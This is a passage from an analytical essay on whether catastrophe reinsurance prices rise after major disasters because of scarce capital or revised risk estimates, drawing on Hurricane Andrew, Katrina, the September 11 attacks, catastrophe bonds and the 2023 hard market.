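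In the year after Hurricane Andrew, prices rose sharply even for the fourteen insurers that had no business in the Southeast. The insurers least exposed to hurricanes, counting all regions, had the largest price increases, which is the opposite of what would happen if prices rose because hurricanes seemed more likely.

A companion study, *On The Pricing of Intermediated Risks* (Froot and O'Connell, 2008), found that prices were generally above fair value, especially after large events. It concluded that reinsurers' market power could not fully explain this and that their high cost of capital seemed to play an important part.

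### How firm the estimate is

The 19–40% estimate is for a $10 billion loss. Froot and O'Connell put Andrew at about $20 billion, and if the effect grows in proportion, their estimates imply that Andrew raised prices by 45% to 130%. This is roughly consistent with their report that prices more than doubled in 1992–94, a period that included other large losses. But it is far too small to explain a price five to seven times the average. The rest came from earlier increases, after windstorms in 1985–86 and Hurricane Hugo in 1989, and from a low starting point, since reinsurers in the 1970s and early 1980s sometimes sold cover for less than its expected loss.

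Stein's main reservation is about the measure of exposure. Each contract in the data covers several perils at one price, so Froot and O'Connell had no separate price for earthquake cover and had to infer how much earthquake risk a contract contained. Two insurers, each with half its business in California, would count as equally exposed even if only one of them insured houses beside a fault line.

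When exposure is measured poorly, some of the price rise specific to exposed contracts will look like a rise common to all contracts. This makes γ too small and β too large, which favours the conclusion that capital matters most. Stein said he would be very surprised if this bias explained the whole result, and he thought the comparison of insurers after Andrew was perhaps the paper's most compelling evidence.

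Froot and O'Connell's own estimates give another reason for caution. When they let the effect of exposure differ by type of disaster, the common price rise after a $10 billion loss fell from over 40% to about 15%, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. When they did the same with regions, the common rise barely changed, at about 18%. I trust the direction of the capital effect more than its size, and the lower estimate more than the higher one.

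The equations in the main table also explain only about 14% of the variation in price changes, so most of the change in a particular contract's price had other causes. Theory suggests that a very large loss should have a more than proportionate effect on price, but Froot and O'Connell didn't find this effect when they sorted losses by type of disaster.

The estimate also does not hold for every disaster. The Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles in January 1994 and cost insurers $12.5 billion. Even by the lower estimate, prices should have risen by about a quarter, but they fell as new reinsurers in Bermuda added billions of dollars of capital.

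### Earthquake cover after Katrina

In 2005 Hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Wilma cost insurers in the United States about $55 billion. Two years later Froot (2007) showed a conference at the Bank for International Settlements what they had done to prices. His slide has what Stein had found missing from the earlier data, separate prices for hurricane and earthquake cover:

| Cover | Industry loss at which it pays | Expected loss | Multiple in 2005 | Multiple in 2006 | Implied premium, % of limit |
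|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hurricane | $50 billion | 2.5% | 1.4 | 6.0 | 3.5 → 15.0 |
| US hurricane | $30 billion | 4.9% | 1.0 | 5.1 | 4.9 → 25.0 |
| US hurricane | $20 billion | 8.1% | 1.4 | 4.0 | 11.3 → 32.4 |
| US earthquake | $20 billion | 3.2% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.8 → 11.5 |
| US earthquake | $15 billion | 4.3% | 1.7 | 3.5 | 7.3 → 15.1 |
| US second event | $10 billion | 5.2% | 1.4 | 4.8 | 7.3 → 25.0 |
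| US second event | $20 billion | 1.2% | – | 10.4 | – → 12.5 |

The last column is the expected loss times the multiple. Second-event cover pays only if two large disasters happen in the period. Froot put an asterisk on two multiples, the 6 for the highest hurricane layer and the 1.4 for the lowest, without explaining why on the slide, so those figures may be less certain than the others.

Froot gives the same expected loss for both years, so the multiple rises as much as the premium. The premium for earthquake cover doubled in a year when three hurricanes had struck but no large American earthquake had. On its face, the doubling is the cleanest available estimate of how much a shortage of capital can add to the price of an unchanged risk.

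Using the same expected loss for 2005 and 2006 is a problem for hurricane cover. Froot says only that the figures come from the models that were standard in the market. If those models predate the hurricanes, the 2006 multiples are too high, because sellers by then believed the risk was greater. If they are the models as revised in 2006, the 2005 multiples are too low, which might explain why cover above $30 billion seems to have cost no more than its expected loss. Either way, the rise in price includes any change in beliefs about hurricane risk.

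### How much the hurricane models changed

Beliefs about hurricane risk did change. In March 2006 Risk Management Solutions (RMS), one of the firms whose models insurers rely on, announced that it would replace the long-run average frequency of hurricanes in its model with a five-year forecast. Insurance Journal's *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent* (2006) reports that the new frequencies included over 30% more major hurricanes making landfall. They would raise average yearly insured losses in Florida, the Southeast and the Gulf Coast by 40%, or closer to 50% compared with the pre-2004 baseline that insurers had been using. RMS also raised its estimates of the damage a given storm does, using $13 billion of claims from 2004 and 2005.

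RMS's forecast relied on judgement as much as measurement. The four climate scientists it had consulted disagreed about why hurricanes had become more frequent, but all thought that a forecast should assume more of them than the long-run average. A second modelling firm, AIR, kept its standard model unchanged and pointed clients to a tool for adopting a more severe forecast.

The new model can't have directly caused all of the price rises. Guy Carpenter's *The World Catastrophe Reinsurance Market* (2006) shows that the price of American catastrophe cover with a constant expected loss of 1% had almost doubled by the January 2006 renewals, two months before RMS announced the model. But RMS had met its scientists in October 2005, and reinsurers could have raised their own estimates of risk after seeing the damage to New Orleans.

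When the model came out, a Morgan Stanley analyst thought it could raise the cost of reinsurance by 40–75%, according to PropertyCasualty360's *New RMS Model Could Spike Re Pricing* (2006). The hurricane premiums on Froot's slide rose by between 186% and 410%, so even a 75% rise from the model would leave most of the increase unexplained.

The revision may have mattered more for the remotest layers, however. A contract that pays only when a hurricane costs more than $50 billion gains twice over, because there are more big storms and each of them does more damage, which pushes some past the threshold. Guy Carpenter reports that a third modelling firm, EQECAT, expected that loss estimates could more than double if users adopted its short-term view. Dividing the rise in each hurricane premium by the rise in expected loss gives the part that the revision doesn't explain:

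| Hurricane layer | Premium in 2006 as a multiple of 2005 | Left over if expected loss rose 40–50% | Left over if expected loss doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $50 billion | 4.3 | 2.9–3.1 | 2.1 |
| Above $30 billion | 5.1 | 3.4–3.6 | 2.6 |
| Above $20 billion | 2.9 | 1.9–2.0 | 1.4 |

In proportional terms, the revision accounts for about a quarter of the price rise in the highest layer if expected losses went up by 40–50%, and about half if they doubled. If they doubled, the remaining rise is close to the doubling in the price of earthquake cover. The other two layers don't match as well, and nobody outside the market knows what expected loss each seller assumed.

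We might expect the leftover part of the price rise to be larger for hurricanes than for earthquakes. A reinsurer that already holds a lot of hurricane risk needs more capital for another hurricane contract than for one covering a different kind of disaster, so a shortage of capital affects hurricane cover most.

### What else could have moved earthquake prices

Revised earthquake models probably had little to do with the price rise. According to Insurance Journal's *Risk Management Solutions Updates Hurricane Model* (2006), the only earthquake models that RMS changed in its May 2006 release were those for the eastern United States and eastern Canada, but an American earthquake that costs insurers $15 billion would most likely be in California.

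Sellers' beliefs don't depend only on models, though. RMS's chief research officer said Katrina had shown how one disaster can set off a cascade of further damage, and that predicting such losses would need a whole new tier of modelling. That lesson could apply to an earthquake in San Francisco as well as to a flood in New Orleans. Sellers who had just seen one set of models underestimate a catastrophe may also have trusted other models less. In either case, a hurricane would have changed beliefs about earthquakes, which Froot and O'Connell's method assumes doesn't happen.

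Cover for Japanese earthquakes and European storms mostly did not become more expensive, which suggests that distrust of models was not general. Guy Carpenter found that rates on line rose by 76% in the United States and 129% in Mexico in 2006, but by only 2% on average in the rest of the world. Within the United States, insurers with little or no business on the Gulf or East Coast had fairly stable prices, and some paid less than the year before.

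These figures fit the simplest version of the capacity constraint model just as poorly. Catastrophes cost American insurers a record $57.7 billion in 2005. Even the lower of Froot and O'Connell's estimates implies that a loss of that size should at least double the price of all American catastrophe cover, including cover far from the coast. In 1993, insurers with no business in the Southeast had paid much more. The difference may be that reinsurers had since learned to price each contract from its own modelled exposure. Guy Carpenter, which had praised catastrophe models for such pricing the year before, thought the market's restraint was new.

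The industry as a whole was not short of capital either. American property and liability insurers ended 2005 with 9.2% more capital than they started with, according to Verisk's *Sound Risk Management and Strong Investment Results Enabled Insurance Industry to Weather* (2006). Guy Carpenter estimates that reinsurers' capital worldwide also grew, although they bore about $40 billion of the year's catastrophe losses, and that investors had added more than $20 billion by the end of December. It concludes that depleted capital did not cause the shortage of cover in the Southeast.

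One likely reason earthquake cover doubled is that higher estimates of hurricane losses tied up capital that reinsurers still had. Suppose a reinsurer has $1 billion of capital and must be able to survive the worst year in 250. If its estimate of that year's losses rises from $1 billion to $1.4 billion, it has to raise money or sell less cover, even if it hasn't paid a single claim. On this account, higher estimates of hurricane risk make capital scarce, which raises the price of earthquake cover, so the two explanations are parts of one process.

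Rating agencies, which judge whether insurers can pay their claims, added to the pressure. Standard & Poor's announced that insurers would face a new capital charge for all perils, including earthquakes, based on the annual loss expected once in 250 years. A.M. Best raised the severity of the second hurricane that insurers must be able to withstand, and reinsurers responded by cutting the limits they offered in the most dangerous zones. A stricter standard can both raise demand for cover and reduce its supply, even if the risk has not changed and no capital has been lost. *The Intermediation of Financial Risks* (Froot, 2008) later named the behaviour of rating firms as one of the root causes of the market's imperfections.

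Froot's earthquake prices also seem to come from a particularly strained part of the market. His contracts pay according to losses of up to $50 billion, far more than one insurer would bear, so these are evidently the whole industry's losses. Reinsurers buy such contracts, called industry loss warranties, to protect themselves. Guy Carpenter says that the ordinary market for reinsuring reinsurers had practically disappeared by 2006, and that warranties against a loss above $30 billion cost three times as much as before Katrina. Sellers often have to set aside the full limit of each contract, so they have little reason to commit that money to earthquake cover for 7% of the limit when hurricane cover pays 15–30%.

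For these reasons I would treat the doubling as roughly the most that scarce capital adds to the price of an unrelated risk, and only where the same sellers choose between that risk and the one that has just caused losses. Catastrophe bonds moved less. On the Swiss Re bonds that Lane and Mahul compared, the multiple rose by about 40%, from 2.5 in June 2005 to 3.5 in June 2006. (The bonds sold in those two years came from different series, but their modelled risk was nearly the same.)

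Investors in these bonds knew about the new view of hurricanes. According to Guy Carpenter's *The Catastrophe Bond Market at Year-End 2006* (2007), documents for bonds exposed to American hurricanes now usually gave two expected losses, one based on the long-run average and one assuming more frequent or more severe storms, and investors tended to price from the higher one. Multiples calculated from the higher figure already allow for the new view, which may be one reason they rose less than the multiples on Froot's slide.

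The hard market of 2006 was also extreme, and it was short. Artemis reports that when Lane's firm compared bond multiples again in January 2023, after another sharp rise in prices, 2006 was the only earlier year in which they had been as high or higher. By June 2007 the multiple on the Swiss Re bonds was back down to 2.8. A quiet hurricane season in between may have calmed some investors, but the modelled expected loss was the same, and a lasting change in beliefs about the risk should not have faded within a year.

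## What did the attacks of 11 September 2001 do to the price of cover?

The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave insurers two reasons to charge more at once. They lost a great deal of capital, and they learned that a risk they had ignored could cost tens of billions of dollars. It was hard to judge how far beliefs about that risk should change, because insurers had almost no record of large terrorist attacks in the United States, whereas a new hurricane can be compared with earlier ones.

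### The loss and the market before it

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the insured loss at $32.5 billion in 2001 dollars, out of about $80 billion of damage. The Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, later gave the same sum adjusted for inflation, $39.5 billion in 2008 dollars (PropertyCasualty360, 2009).

Nobody knew the final loss when insurers were setting prices for 2002. Hartwig (2002) reports in *September 11, 2001* that estimates late in 2001 ran from $25 billion to $70 billion, and in August 2002 he still expected about $40 billion. Insurers negotiating renewals that winter may have feared a loss twice as large as the actual one.

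Prices were already rising before the attacks, after a long decline. On Hartwig's figures, the cost of risk to American businesses fell from $8.30 per $1,000 of revenue in 1992 to $4.83 in 2000, a larger fall than he thought claims or investment returns could justify. A year after the attacks, an editor at Insurance Journal wrote that the industry had already been heading slowly for a hard market. Cummins and Lewis (2002), in *Catastrophic Events, Parameter Uncertainty and the Breakdown of Implicit Long-Term Contracting*, describe a market hardening before September.

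The capital of American property and liability insurers also fell, from $317.4 billion at the end of 2000 to $298.2 billion by June 2001, after poor underwriting results, heavy catastrophe losses and lower share prices. Hartwig argues that only about $100 billion of this backed the kinds of commercial cover likely to face terrorism claims, and that the attacks cut that amount to as little as $80 billion. He was the Institute's chief economist and was making the industry's case for federal help, so he had a reason to choose a low figure.

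If he is right, insurers lost a fifth of the relevant capital, the same share as in the earlier worked example. In that example, the price rose by 25% if the elasticity of demand was −1 and by 56% if it was −0.5. The example describes fully collateralised catastrophe cover, so it's only a rough guide to commercial insurance, but it suggests that lost capital alone could have caused a large price increase.

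Hartwig estimates that insurers and reinsurers withdrew roughly another $40 billion of capacity by pulling back from key markets. They still had that money, but cover became scarcer because their beliefs about risk had changed and they no longer wanted to risk it on the same business.

### Catastrophe bonds and other unrelated cover

The attacks did not make hurricanes or earthquakes more likely, so a change in catastrophe bond prices is fairly good evidence of a capital effect. Froot's 2007 slides chart these prices from June to November 2001 under the title "The Impact of Unrelated Perils on Prices". The chart's scale runs from 97.5 to 100, so prices can't have fallen by more than about 2.5% of face value.

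Euromoney's *One man's catastrophe is another's fortune* reports that spreads on these bonds had widened by about one percentage point some months after the attacks. That takes nearly 2% off the price of a bond with two years left to run, which is consistent with Froot's chart.

Euromoney described the change in bond spreads as negligible compared with the rise of about 30% in insurance and reinsurance rates, but it was comparing percentage points with a percentage. If a bond paid 4% over its benchmark, one extra percentage point raises the spread by 25%. On the bonds that SCOR sold in 2000, it would raise the spread by 36% for the safest slice and 7% for the riskiest.

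Investors in these bonds had lost no principal to the attacks. The attacks most likely affected the bonds by making reinsurance more expensive, so insurers were willing to pay more to use the bonds instead and investors could ask for higher returns. General nervousness may also have played a part, but Cummins and Lewis found that overall stock market volatility was back to normal within a month.

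Hartwig estimated that the cost of risk for ordinary commercial insurance rose by 15% in 2001 and 30% in 2002. He attributed about half of the 2002 increase to terrorism and the other half to older causes, such as medical inflation and larger jury awards. He attributed none of it to scarce capital, although he describes the loss of capital at length. He gives no method for the split, so it is probably a judgement.

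The two increases together would have brought the cost to about $7.22 per $1,000 of revenue, still below the 1992 level, so part of the rise was a recovery from very low prices. Whether that part was a capital effect depends on whether Winter or Gron is right about soft-market prices.

### Ordinary policies for airports and bridges

Airports and famous bridges were obvious targets. Many of their insurers took terrorism out of the ordinary policy when they renewed it, so we can compare an old price that included terrorism with a new price that didn't:

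| Buyer | Old premium, with terrorism cover | New premium, without it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucson airport | $200,000 | $400,000 | 100% |
| New Orleans airport | $321,000 | $520,350 | 62% |
| Golden Gate Bridge | $550,000 | $1,100,000 | 100% |

The Tucson figures, from Insurance Journal (2001), are what the airport expected to pay two months after the attacks. The New Orleans figures come from testimony to Congress by Williams (2001), and both policies had a limit of $300 million. The insurer also cut the bridge's liability cover from $125 million to $50 million, according to the San Diego Tribune (2002), so the table understates the increase in the price of the bridge's cover.

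These policies cost 62–100% more even though they covered less. A higher risk of terrorism can't directly explain the increase, because the insurers no longer covered terrorism. Some of the increase must have come from scarce capital and some from the hard market that was already developing.

Insurers also reassessed risks other than terrorism, because the attacks had produced large claims in property, aviation, liability, workers' compensation and life insurance on the same day. An insurer that had counted on these lines to balance each other now needed more capital for all of them, even if the average claim in each had not changed.

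The buyers in the table are not typical. Their officials were complaining to Congress or to reporters, and buyers with small increases rarely do that. The 30% increase that Euromoney reports is a better guide to the ordinary buyer.

Tucson also had an estimate of $600,000 for a policy that kept terrorism cover. Half of the $400,000 increase was for terrorism and half for everything else, so even for a likely target, much of the increase had no direct connection with terrorism.

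### The price of terrorism cover

Before the attacks, terrorism cover had no separate price. Kunreuther and Pauly explain in *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance* that property policies once covered only the causes of loss they named. Over time, insurers moved to policies that covered everything except listed exclusions, and terrorism was not listed. The bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995 cost insurers $510 million and $125 million, but insurers kept including the cover for little or nothing. Cummins and Lewis say insurers treated the probability of an attack on a private company in the United States as effectively zero.

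After the attacks, reinsurers excluded terrorism from the contracts they renewed on 1 January 2002, the renewal date for about 70% of all reinsurance contracts. By August, 45 states had allowed insurers to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. Buyers who still wanted terrorism cover had to find a separate policy, and by the middle of 2002 fewer than half of commercial customers had any.

The best-known price from this period is for insuring Chicago's O'Hare Airport. Trout reports that the airport's ratio of premium to cover rose more than 275-fold, and gives this as an example of how insurers treated even non-terrorism insurance. The figure seems to come from Walter Knorr, Chicago's chief financial officer, who testified to a Senate committee in October 2001. Knorr (2001) stated in *Prepared Statement of Walter K. Knorr* that the city had paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of cover,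 that its insurer had cancelled the policy, and that a new one would cost $6.95 million for $150 million.

By those numbers, the rate on line rose from 0.017% to 4.63%, a 278-fold increase. But the policy covered only liability for war and terrorism, at O'Hare and Midway airports together. For the airports' ordinary property and liability insurance, Knorr had heard that premiums might double, triple or quadruple. The 278-fold increase was therefore in the price of covering the peril that had just struck, and the higher premium was a quote, which the city may never have paid.

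The lower limit also inflates the ratio. The premium itself rose about 56-fold, for a fifth of the cover. The fairer figure is 56 if most claims would have been below $150 million, because the smaller policy then carried nearly the same risk as the old one, and 278 if a claim would usually have used up the whole limit.

On a chart in Froot's slides, the multiple on catastrophe reinsurance never goes above 8 between 1989 and 2000, even after Hurricane Andrew. Even if scarce capital had raised Chicago's multiple from 1 to 8, which is a generous allowance, the rest of the increase would still be between seven-fold and thirty-five-fold. Most of that must reflect the insurer's new view of the risk, though the old premium was a token charge and a poor measure of what insurers had believed before.

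Even so, the quote says little about how likely the insurer thought an attack was. The table shows what the rate of 4.63% would imply for different multiples:

| Multiple | Expected loss, % of limit | One loss of the full limit every |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 43 years |
| 5 | 0.9 | 108 years |
| 10 | 0.5 | 216 years |
| 20 | 0.2 | 432 years |

Insurers had models to estimate the expected loss from hurricanes and earthquakes, but there was no accepted model for terrorism, so nobody could say which row was right. A quote is hardest to split into expected loss and multiple when it covers the peril that has just struck, because the event has changed both.

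Uncertainty about the chance of a loss also raises the price of cover. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 separate policies with a limit of $1 million each, and knows that each has a 2% chance of a full loss. It expects claims of $20 million, with a standard deviation of about $4.4 million. If the chance could instead be 1% or 3% for all the policies, and the insurer thinks both equally likely, it still expects claims of $20 million. But the standard deviation rises to about $10.9 million, because a wrong estimate is wrong for every policy at once. The insurer needs more capital for the same expected loss, so it charges more.

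Other quotes for terrorism cover varied widely. The Golden Gate Bridge could have bought $90 million of cover for $550,000, a rate on line of 0.6%, but only if it also bought an expensive property policy. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that covering a $20 million office building cost nearly $1.5 million, or 7.5%. If that premium was five times the expected loss, the expected loss was 1.5% a year, which is equivalent to terrorists destroying about fifteen of every thousand such buildings each year.

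No insurer can have believed that, so the quote must have been a very large multiple of the expected loss. The seller may have set a high price because it did not want the business. Buyers could not easily refuse, since lenders were demanding terrorism insurance.

### What investors expected

Share prices provide different evidence, because investors had to weigh the claims against the profits insurers might make afterwards. Cummins and Lewis studied 43 American property and liability insurers, each with a market value of more than $500 million. They used 250 trading days up to the end of August 2001 to estimate how each company's shares normally moved with the market, and counted any departure from that pattern after the attacks as an abnormal return.

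Insurers' average abnormal return was about −4% on the first day and −5% over the first week. They regained about 3% over the next 25 days, but the recovery depended on financial strength. Insurers with the top two grades from the rating agency A.M. Best gained, while those one step lower kept losing, and the difference was significant at the 1% level.

The larger rebound among strong insurers is what we would expect if capital was scarce, because they could still sell cover at the new prices. We would also expect it if worried customers moved from weak insurers to strong ones, which would not require any rise in the average price. The study can't separate these two explanations. It lists other possible reasons for the rebound, including the absence of further attacks and the hope of federal help, but these would also have helped weak insurers and don't easily explain the gap.

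The standard deviation of abnormal returns nearly doubled in the first week after the attacks, from 0.065 to 0.118, and was 0.128 over the first 20 days. It also stayed high after Hurricane Andrew, but it barely moved after the 1994 Northridge earthquake. Cummins and Lewis interpret this pattern as a sign that Andrew and the attacks gave investors new information about possible losses, while by 1994 investors already expected large earthquakes.

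According to Hartwig, the shares of property and liability insurers fell only 1.9% over 2001, while the S&P 500 fell 13%. If premiums had risen just enough to pay for higher expected claims, insurers could not have earned back what they had lost. Investors seem to have expected a larger rise, which supports a capital effect, though they may also have expected insurers to drop terrorism cover without lowering their prices.

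Cummins and Lewis raise another possibility. Reinsurers often have an unwritten understanding with customers that they will pay large claims in bad years and recover part of the money through higher premiums later. Such a price rise is a repayment, and it could happen even if the risk were unchanged and capital plentiful. Doherty, Lamm-Tennant and Starks (2003), in *Insuring September 11th*, used insurers' share prices to test this idea alongside the capacity constraint theory and a theory about when insurers find it worthwhile to reinvest after a loss.

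### How quickly capital returned and prices fell

Investors quickly replaced most of the lost capital. Hartwig counts 40 insurers that had raised $20.5 billion by the end of 2001, and 66 that had raised $28 billion by mid-July 2002. The $28 billion was about 70% of Hartwig's estimate of the loss and 86% of Trout's, which was $32.5 billion. Outside capital seems to have been easier to get than in the earlier periods that Gron and Lucas studied.

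Most of the new capital went to reinsurance and specialised lines where cover was scarcest, and little went directly to terrorism. Investors set up new companies in Bermuda, as they had after Hurricane Andrew. One of them, AXIS, was selling terrorism cover by July 2002, with a limit of $100 million and a premium of 1–2% of the limit. Arch, also in Bermuda, offered terrorism cover at prices that depended on the customer.

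New capital did not immediately stop prices from rising, and most major commercial lines were still getting more expensive in the second quarter of 2002. American insurers had lost a record $53 billion on underwriting in 2001, only partly because of the attacks. Insurers were also still correcting the low prices of the 1990s.

Terrorism cover became easier to find sooner. Early in 2002, insurers rarely offered limits above $150 million, and rates of 7–10% were not unusual. By July several offered up to $500 million, and Lloyd's of London was quoting 1–5%. These rates apply to different buildings, so they don't measure the fall precisely. Some buyers still paid a great deal, as with the office building at 7.5% in November.

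The hard period lasted about three years in the wider market. In Insurance Journal (2004), New York's insurance superintendent said the market had rebounded but not completely recovered. PropertyCasualty360 describes a surge of capacity from 2004 to 2007 and strong competition among sellers. According to figures Froot later presented, some American hurricane cover cost little more than its expected loss by 2005. Terrorism premiums from those years are harder to interpret because a 2002 law committed the federal government to sharing the largest losses.

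## What happens to prices when outside investors bring in capital?

After 2001, most investors who wanted to profit from high insurance prices bought shares in insurers or founded new ones. Since then, a growing proportion of the money has gone into catastrophe bonds and similar contracts, which let pension funds, hedge funds and specialised fund managers bear the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes without owning an insurer. The industry calls this money alternative capital.

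### How a catastrophe bond works

The insurer that wants cover, called the sponsor, signs a reinsurance agreement with a special purpose vehicle, a company, usually offshore, that exists only for this deal (Carayannopoulos and Perez, 2015, *Diversification through catastrophe bonds*). The vehicle sells the bond to investors and sets the proceeds aside as collateral.

Suppose the bond is for $100 million and has an expected loss of 2% a year. The vehicle puts the $100 million in safe short-term investments that earn 4%, and the sponsor pays a spread of 6%. Investors receive both, or $10 million a year, as long as no qualifying disaster occurs. The sponsor's $6 million is the insurance premium, and the multiple is 3 (6% divided by 2%). If no qualifying disaster occurs before the bond matures, investors get their $100 million back. If one does, the vehicle pays some or all of the collateral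 to the sponsor.

The contract defines a qualifying disaster by a trigger. Some bonds pay according to the sponsor's own claims, others according to the whole industry's losses or a physical measurement such as wind speed. With an industry trigger that starts at $50 billion and ends at $60 billion, a $55 billion hurricane costs investors half their principal. The sponsor might have suffered more or less than that, and has to live with the difference. (Catastrophe bonds for AI disasters, which some people have proposed, would need a trigger too, and there is no obvious equivalent of wind speed.)

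Even with a well-chosen trigger, investors still depend on the model that estimated how often it would be met. Investors in one bond, Kamp Re, lost part of their principal after Hurricane Katrina, even though a hurricane as common as Katrina was supposed to be should not have affected the bond.

### Why this money moves quickly

The Kamp Re example comes from *Has Hurricane Ian taken us to the brink of a major reinsurance* (Lohmann, 2022), a marketing paper by the head of catastrophe investments at the fund manager Schroders. Lohmann was selling funds that profit from high premiums, so his forecasts deserve some suspicion, but his account of how capital arrived after past disasters is useful.

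Investors founded eight reinsurers in Bermuda after Hurricane Andrew, nine new companies after the 2001 attacks and six after Katrina. In the year from December 2005 they also funded 19 sidecars, temporary vehicles that let investors take a share of an existing reinsurer's business and use its staff and customers. Only two major new insurers or reinsurers appeared between 2017 and 2022. By then a start-up needed more than $1 billion and skilled staff to earn a credit rating, and investors could get in and out of bonds and sidecars much faster.

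*The Credit Crisis and Insurance-Linked Securities* notes that investors can take on catastrophe risk through catastrophe bonds without being regulated as insurers.

Outside investors can also get out more easily. A reinsurer's shareholders can sell their shares, but the money stays in the company until it pays dividends or buys shares back. An investor in a catastrophe bond can leave by not buying another when it matures, typically after about three years, and many of the private contracts that funds sign last only a year. Selling a bond early doesn't reduce the sponsor's cover, though the lower price shows what the next bond would cost. The main obstacle to leaving is a recent disaster, because collateral that may still have to pay claims stays locked up until the sponsor knows what it owes.

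Outside capital should make hard markets shorter, since it can arrive within months of a price rise. It could also make prices less stable, because a pension fund can move its money to corporate bonds in bad years, while reinsurers stay because reinsurance is their only business.

### The financial crisis of 2008

The crisis was a good test of this worry because it began in mortgage lending and had nothing to do with the weather. Madigan reports in *Cat bonds return* that the market for catastrophe bonds dried up in 2008 and early 2009, and that wide spreads helped bring investors back. Hurricanes Gustav and Ike struck in 2008, but they were the only storms since 2005 to cause significant damage on the American Gulf and East Coasts.

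Issue prices give little information about the catastrophe bond market when few new bonds are being sold. *The Impact of the financial crisis and natural catastrophes on CAT Bonds*, by Gürtler, Hibbeln and Winkelvos, therefore uses data from the secondary market, where investors trade existing bonds. It examines how each bond's premium depended on its expected loss and other factors, and whether this changed after Hurricane Katrina and during the financial crisis. Both events had a significant effect. Premiums also tended to be higher when corporate bond spreads were higher, so the paper rejects the common claim that catastrophe bonds are unconnected to the rest of the financial market.

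The rise after natural catastrophes came mainly from a larger coefficient on the modelled expected loss. If the coefficient goes from 2 to 3, a bond with an expected loss of 1% has to pay one percentage point more, and a bond with an expected loss of 4% has to pay four points more. That change could happen either because investors wanted a better return for the same risk or because they thought the true risk was one and a half times the modelled risk, so the Katrina result leaves Froot and O'Connell's question open. The link with corporate spreads is better evidence that investors wanted a higher return for the same risk, since it's hard to see how a worse outlook for companies could change anyone's view of hurricanes.

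Part of the rise in spreads in 2008 reflected a real financial risk. Before the crisis, the vehicles that issued catastrophe bonds often held their collateral in ordinary securities and relied on an investment bank to make up any shortfall. Lehman Brothers had that role for four catastrophe bonds when it failed in September 2008. Investors in those bonds then had to worry about the collateral as well as catastrophes, and Madigan says that rethinking how to invest collateral helped the market recover. Holding collateral in safe government securities largely removes this part of the spread, but investors still compare catastrophe bonds with other investments.

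Dieckmann (2011), in *A Consumption-Based Evaluation of the Cat Bond Market*, explains the connection differently. He found that returns on catastrophe bonds move with consumption, and built a model in which investors get used to a standard of living and hate to come close to losing it. A catastrophe might push them closer, so they want a higher return for bearing that risk. The model can explain why the prices of cover for different perils move together and why catastrophe bonds pay more than corporate bonds with the same rating.

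But the model needs catastrophes that cut consumer spending by 1% to 3%. One percent of American consumer spending in 2005 was about $90 billion, more than the $55 billion that Katrina, Rita and Wilma cost insurers in the United States. Counting uninsured losses narrows the gap, but only a very bad year would reach the low end of his range. If he is right, some of what looks like a capital effect would remain even if capital were unlimited, because it would depend on how well off investors feel.

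### The inflow of the 2010s and the muted response to 2017

Interest rates stayed near zero for years after the 2008 financial crisis, and a bond that paid several percent for bearing hurricane risk looked attractive to a pension fund. Alternative capital roughly tripled between 2011 and 2017, to about $90 billion.

Prices fell through most of this period. Guy Carpenter's global index of rates on line for property catastrophe reinsurance reached its low in 2017. According to *Guy Carpenter Global Property Catastrophe Rate-On-Line Index*, a page kept by the trade news site Artemis, the index in January 2026 was 38% above that low and higher than in any year from 2014 to 2022. This implies that the 2013 level was higher still, and if so, the index fell by more than a quarter in four years. The steepest drop in the United States came in 2014.

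According to Lohmann, 2011 was probably the most expensive year insurers had ever had, because of earthquakes in Japan and New Zealand and floods in Thailand. The next five years were comparatively calm. That might have persuaded some sellers that the risk was lower, so new capital may not explain the whole fall in prices. However, models built on a century of storms change little after five quiet years.

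Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria and wildfires in California made 2017 the second most expensive year on record at the time. Lohmann puts insured catastrophe losses at more than $50 billion in each year from 2017. Froot and O'Connell's lower estimate implies that American prices should have about doubled.

After the 2017 hurricanes, premiums rose by less than sellers had hoped, which Lohmann attributes partly to new capital. Existing investors added to their holdings, new ones joined them, and alternative capital reached a new high in 2018. Insurance Insider's *Guy Carpenter property cat RoL index up 15% at mid-year*, which appears to date from 2022, describes a rise of about 15% in the American index as the largest since 2006, so the increase after the 2017 hurricanes must have been smaller.

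This is roughly how capital would behave if it could move freely. Outsiders invested in search of better returns, and their money held the price down. The calm years beforehand also helped keep it down, since insurers had absorbed many of their earlier losses without calling on reinsurance. The price alone could not have shown whether sellers thought 2017 was bad luck or a sign of worse to come.

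### The retreat of 2022 and the hard market of January 2023

Investors didn't step in five years later, when Hurricane Ian hit Florida in September 2022. Prices had already been rising for some time. Lohmann counts more than $500 billion of insured catastrophe losses since 2017, excluding Ian, and several reinsurers had already announced that they would cut back on catastrophe cover or stop offering it. Based on market prices at the end of September, investors in catastrophe bonds faced losses of as much as $3.5 billion. The catastrophe bond market had never had a large loss of principal before.

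The bigger change was in financial markets. Central banks raised interest rates, which lowered the value of the bonds reinsurers owned. Doherty and Garven described the same mechanism for an earlier period. Lohmann cites an estimate by the broker Aon that reinsurance capital fell by 12% in the first half of 2022. Shares were falling too, and investors who were unsure what inflation would do to old claims didn't want to put money into reinsurers.

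Meanwhile, inflation had raised the value of insured buildings, and Lohmann expected demand for catastrophe cover to grow by at least 10%. With capital at 88% of its old level and demand at 110%, there is enough capital for about 80% of the cover that buyers would want at the old price. The earlier worked example had the same shortfall, which raised the price by 25–56% for elasticities between −1 and −0.5.

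This account is simplified. Most reinsurance capital backs other kinds of business, and the 12% fall was partly a matter of accounting. A bond that has dropped in price still repays in full at maturity, and higher interest rates make future claims cheaper to fund. Lohmann thought inflation outweighed the benefit of higher rates, because rates had not kept up with it.

The January 2023 renewals brought what AM Best (2026) calls a severe market dislocation, with much higher risk-adjusted prices and stricter terms. Reinsurers withdrew from the lower layers of cover, so insurers pay more of the losses from moderate storms themselves. According to figures Artemis reports, the global index rose by at least 23% between 2022 and its 2024 peak, when it was about 70% above its 2017 low.

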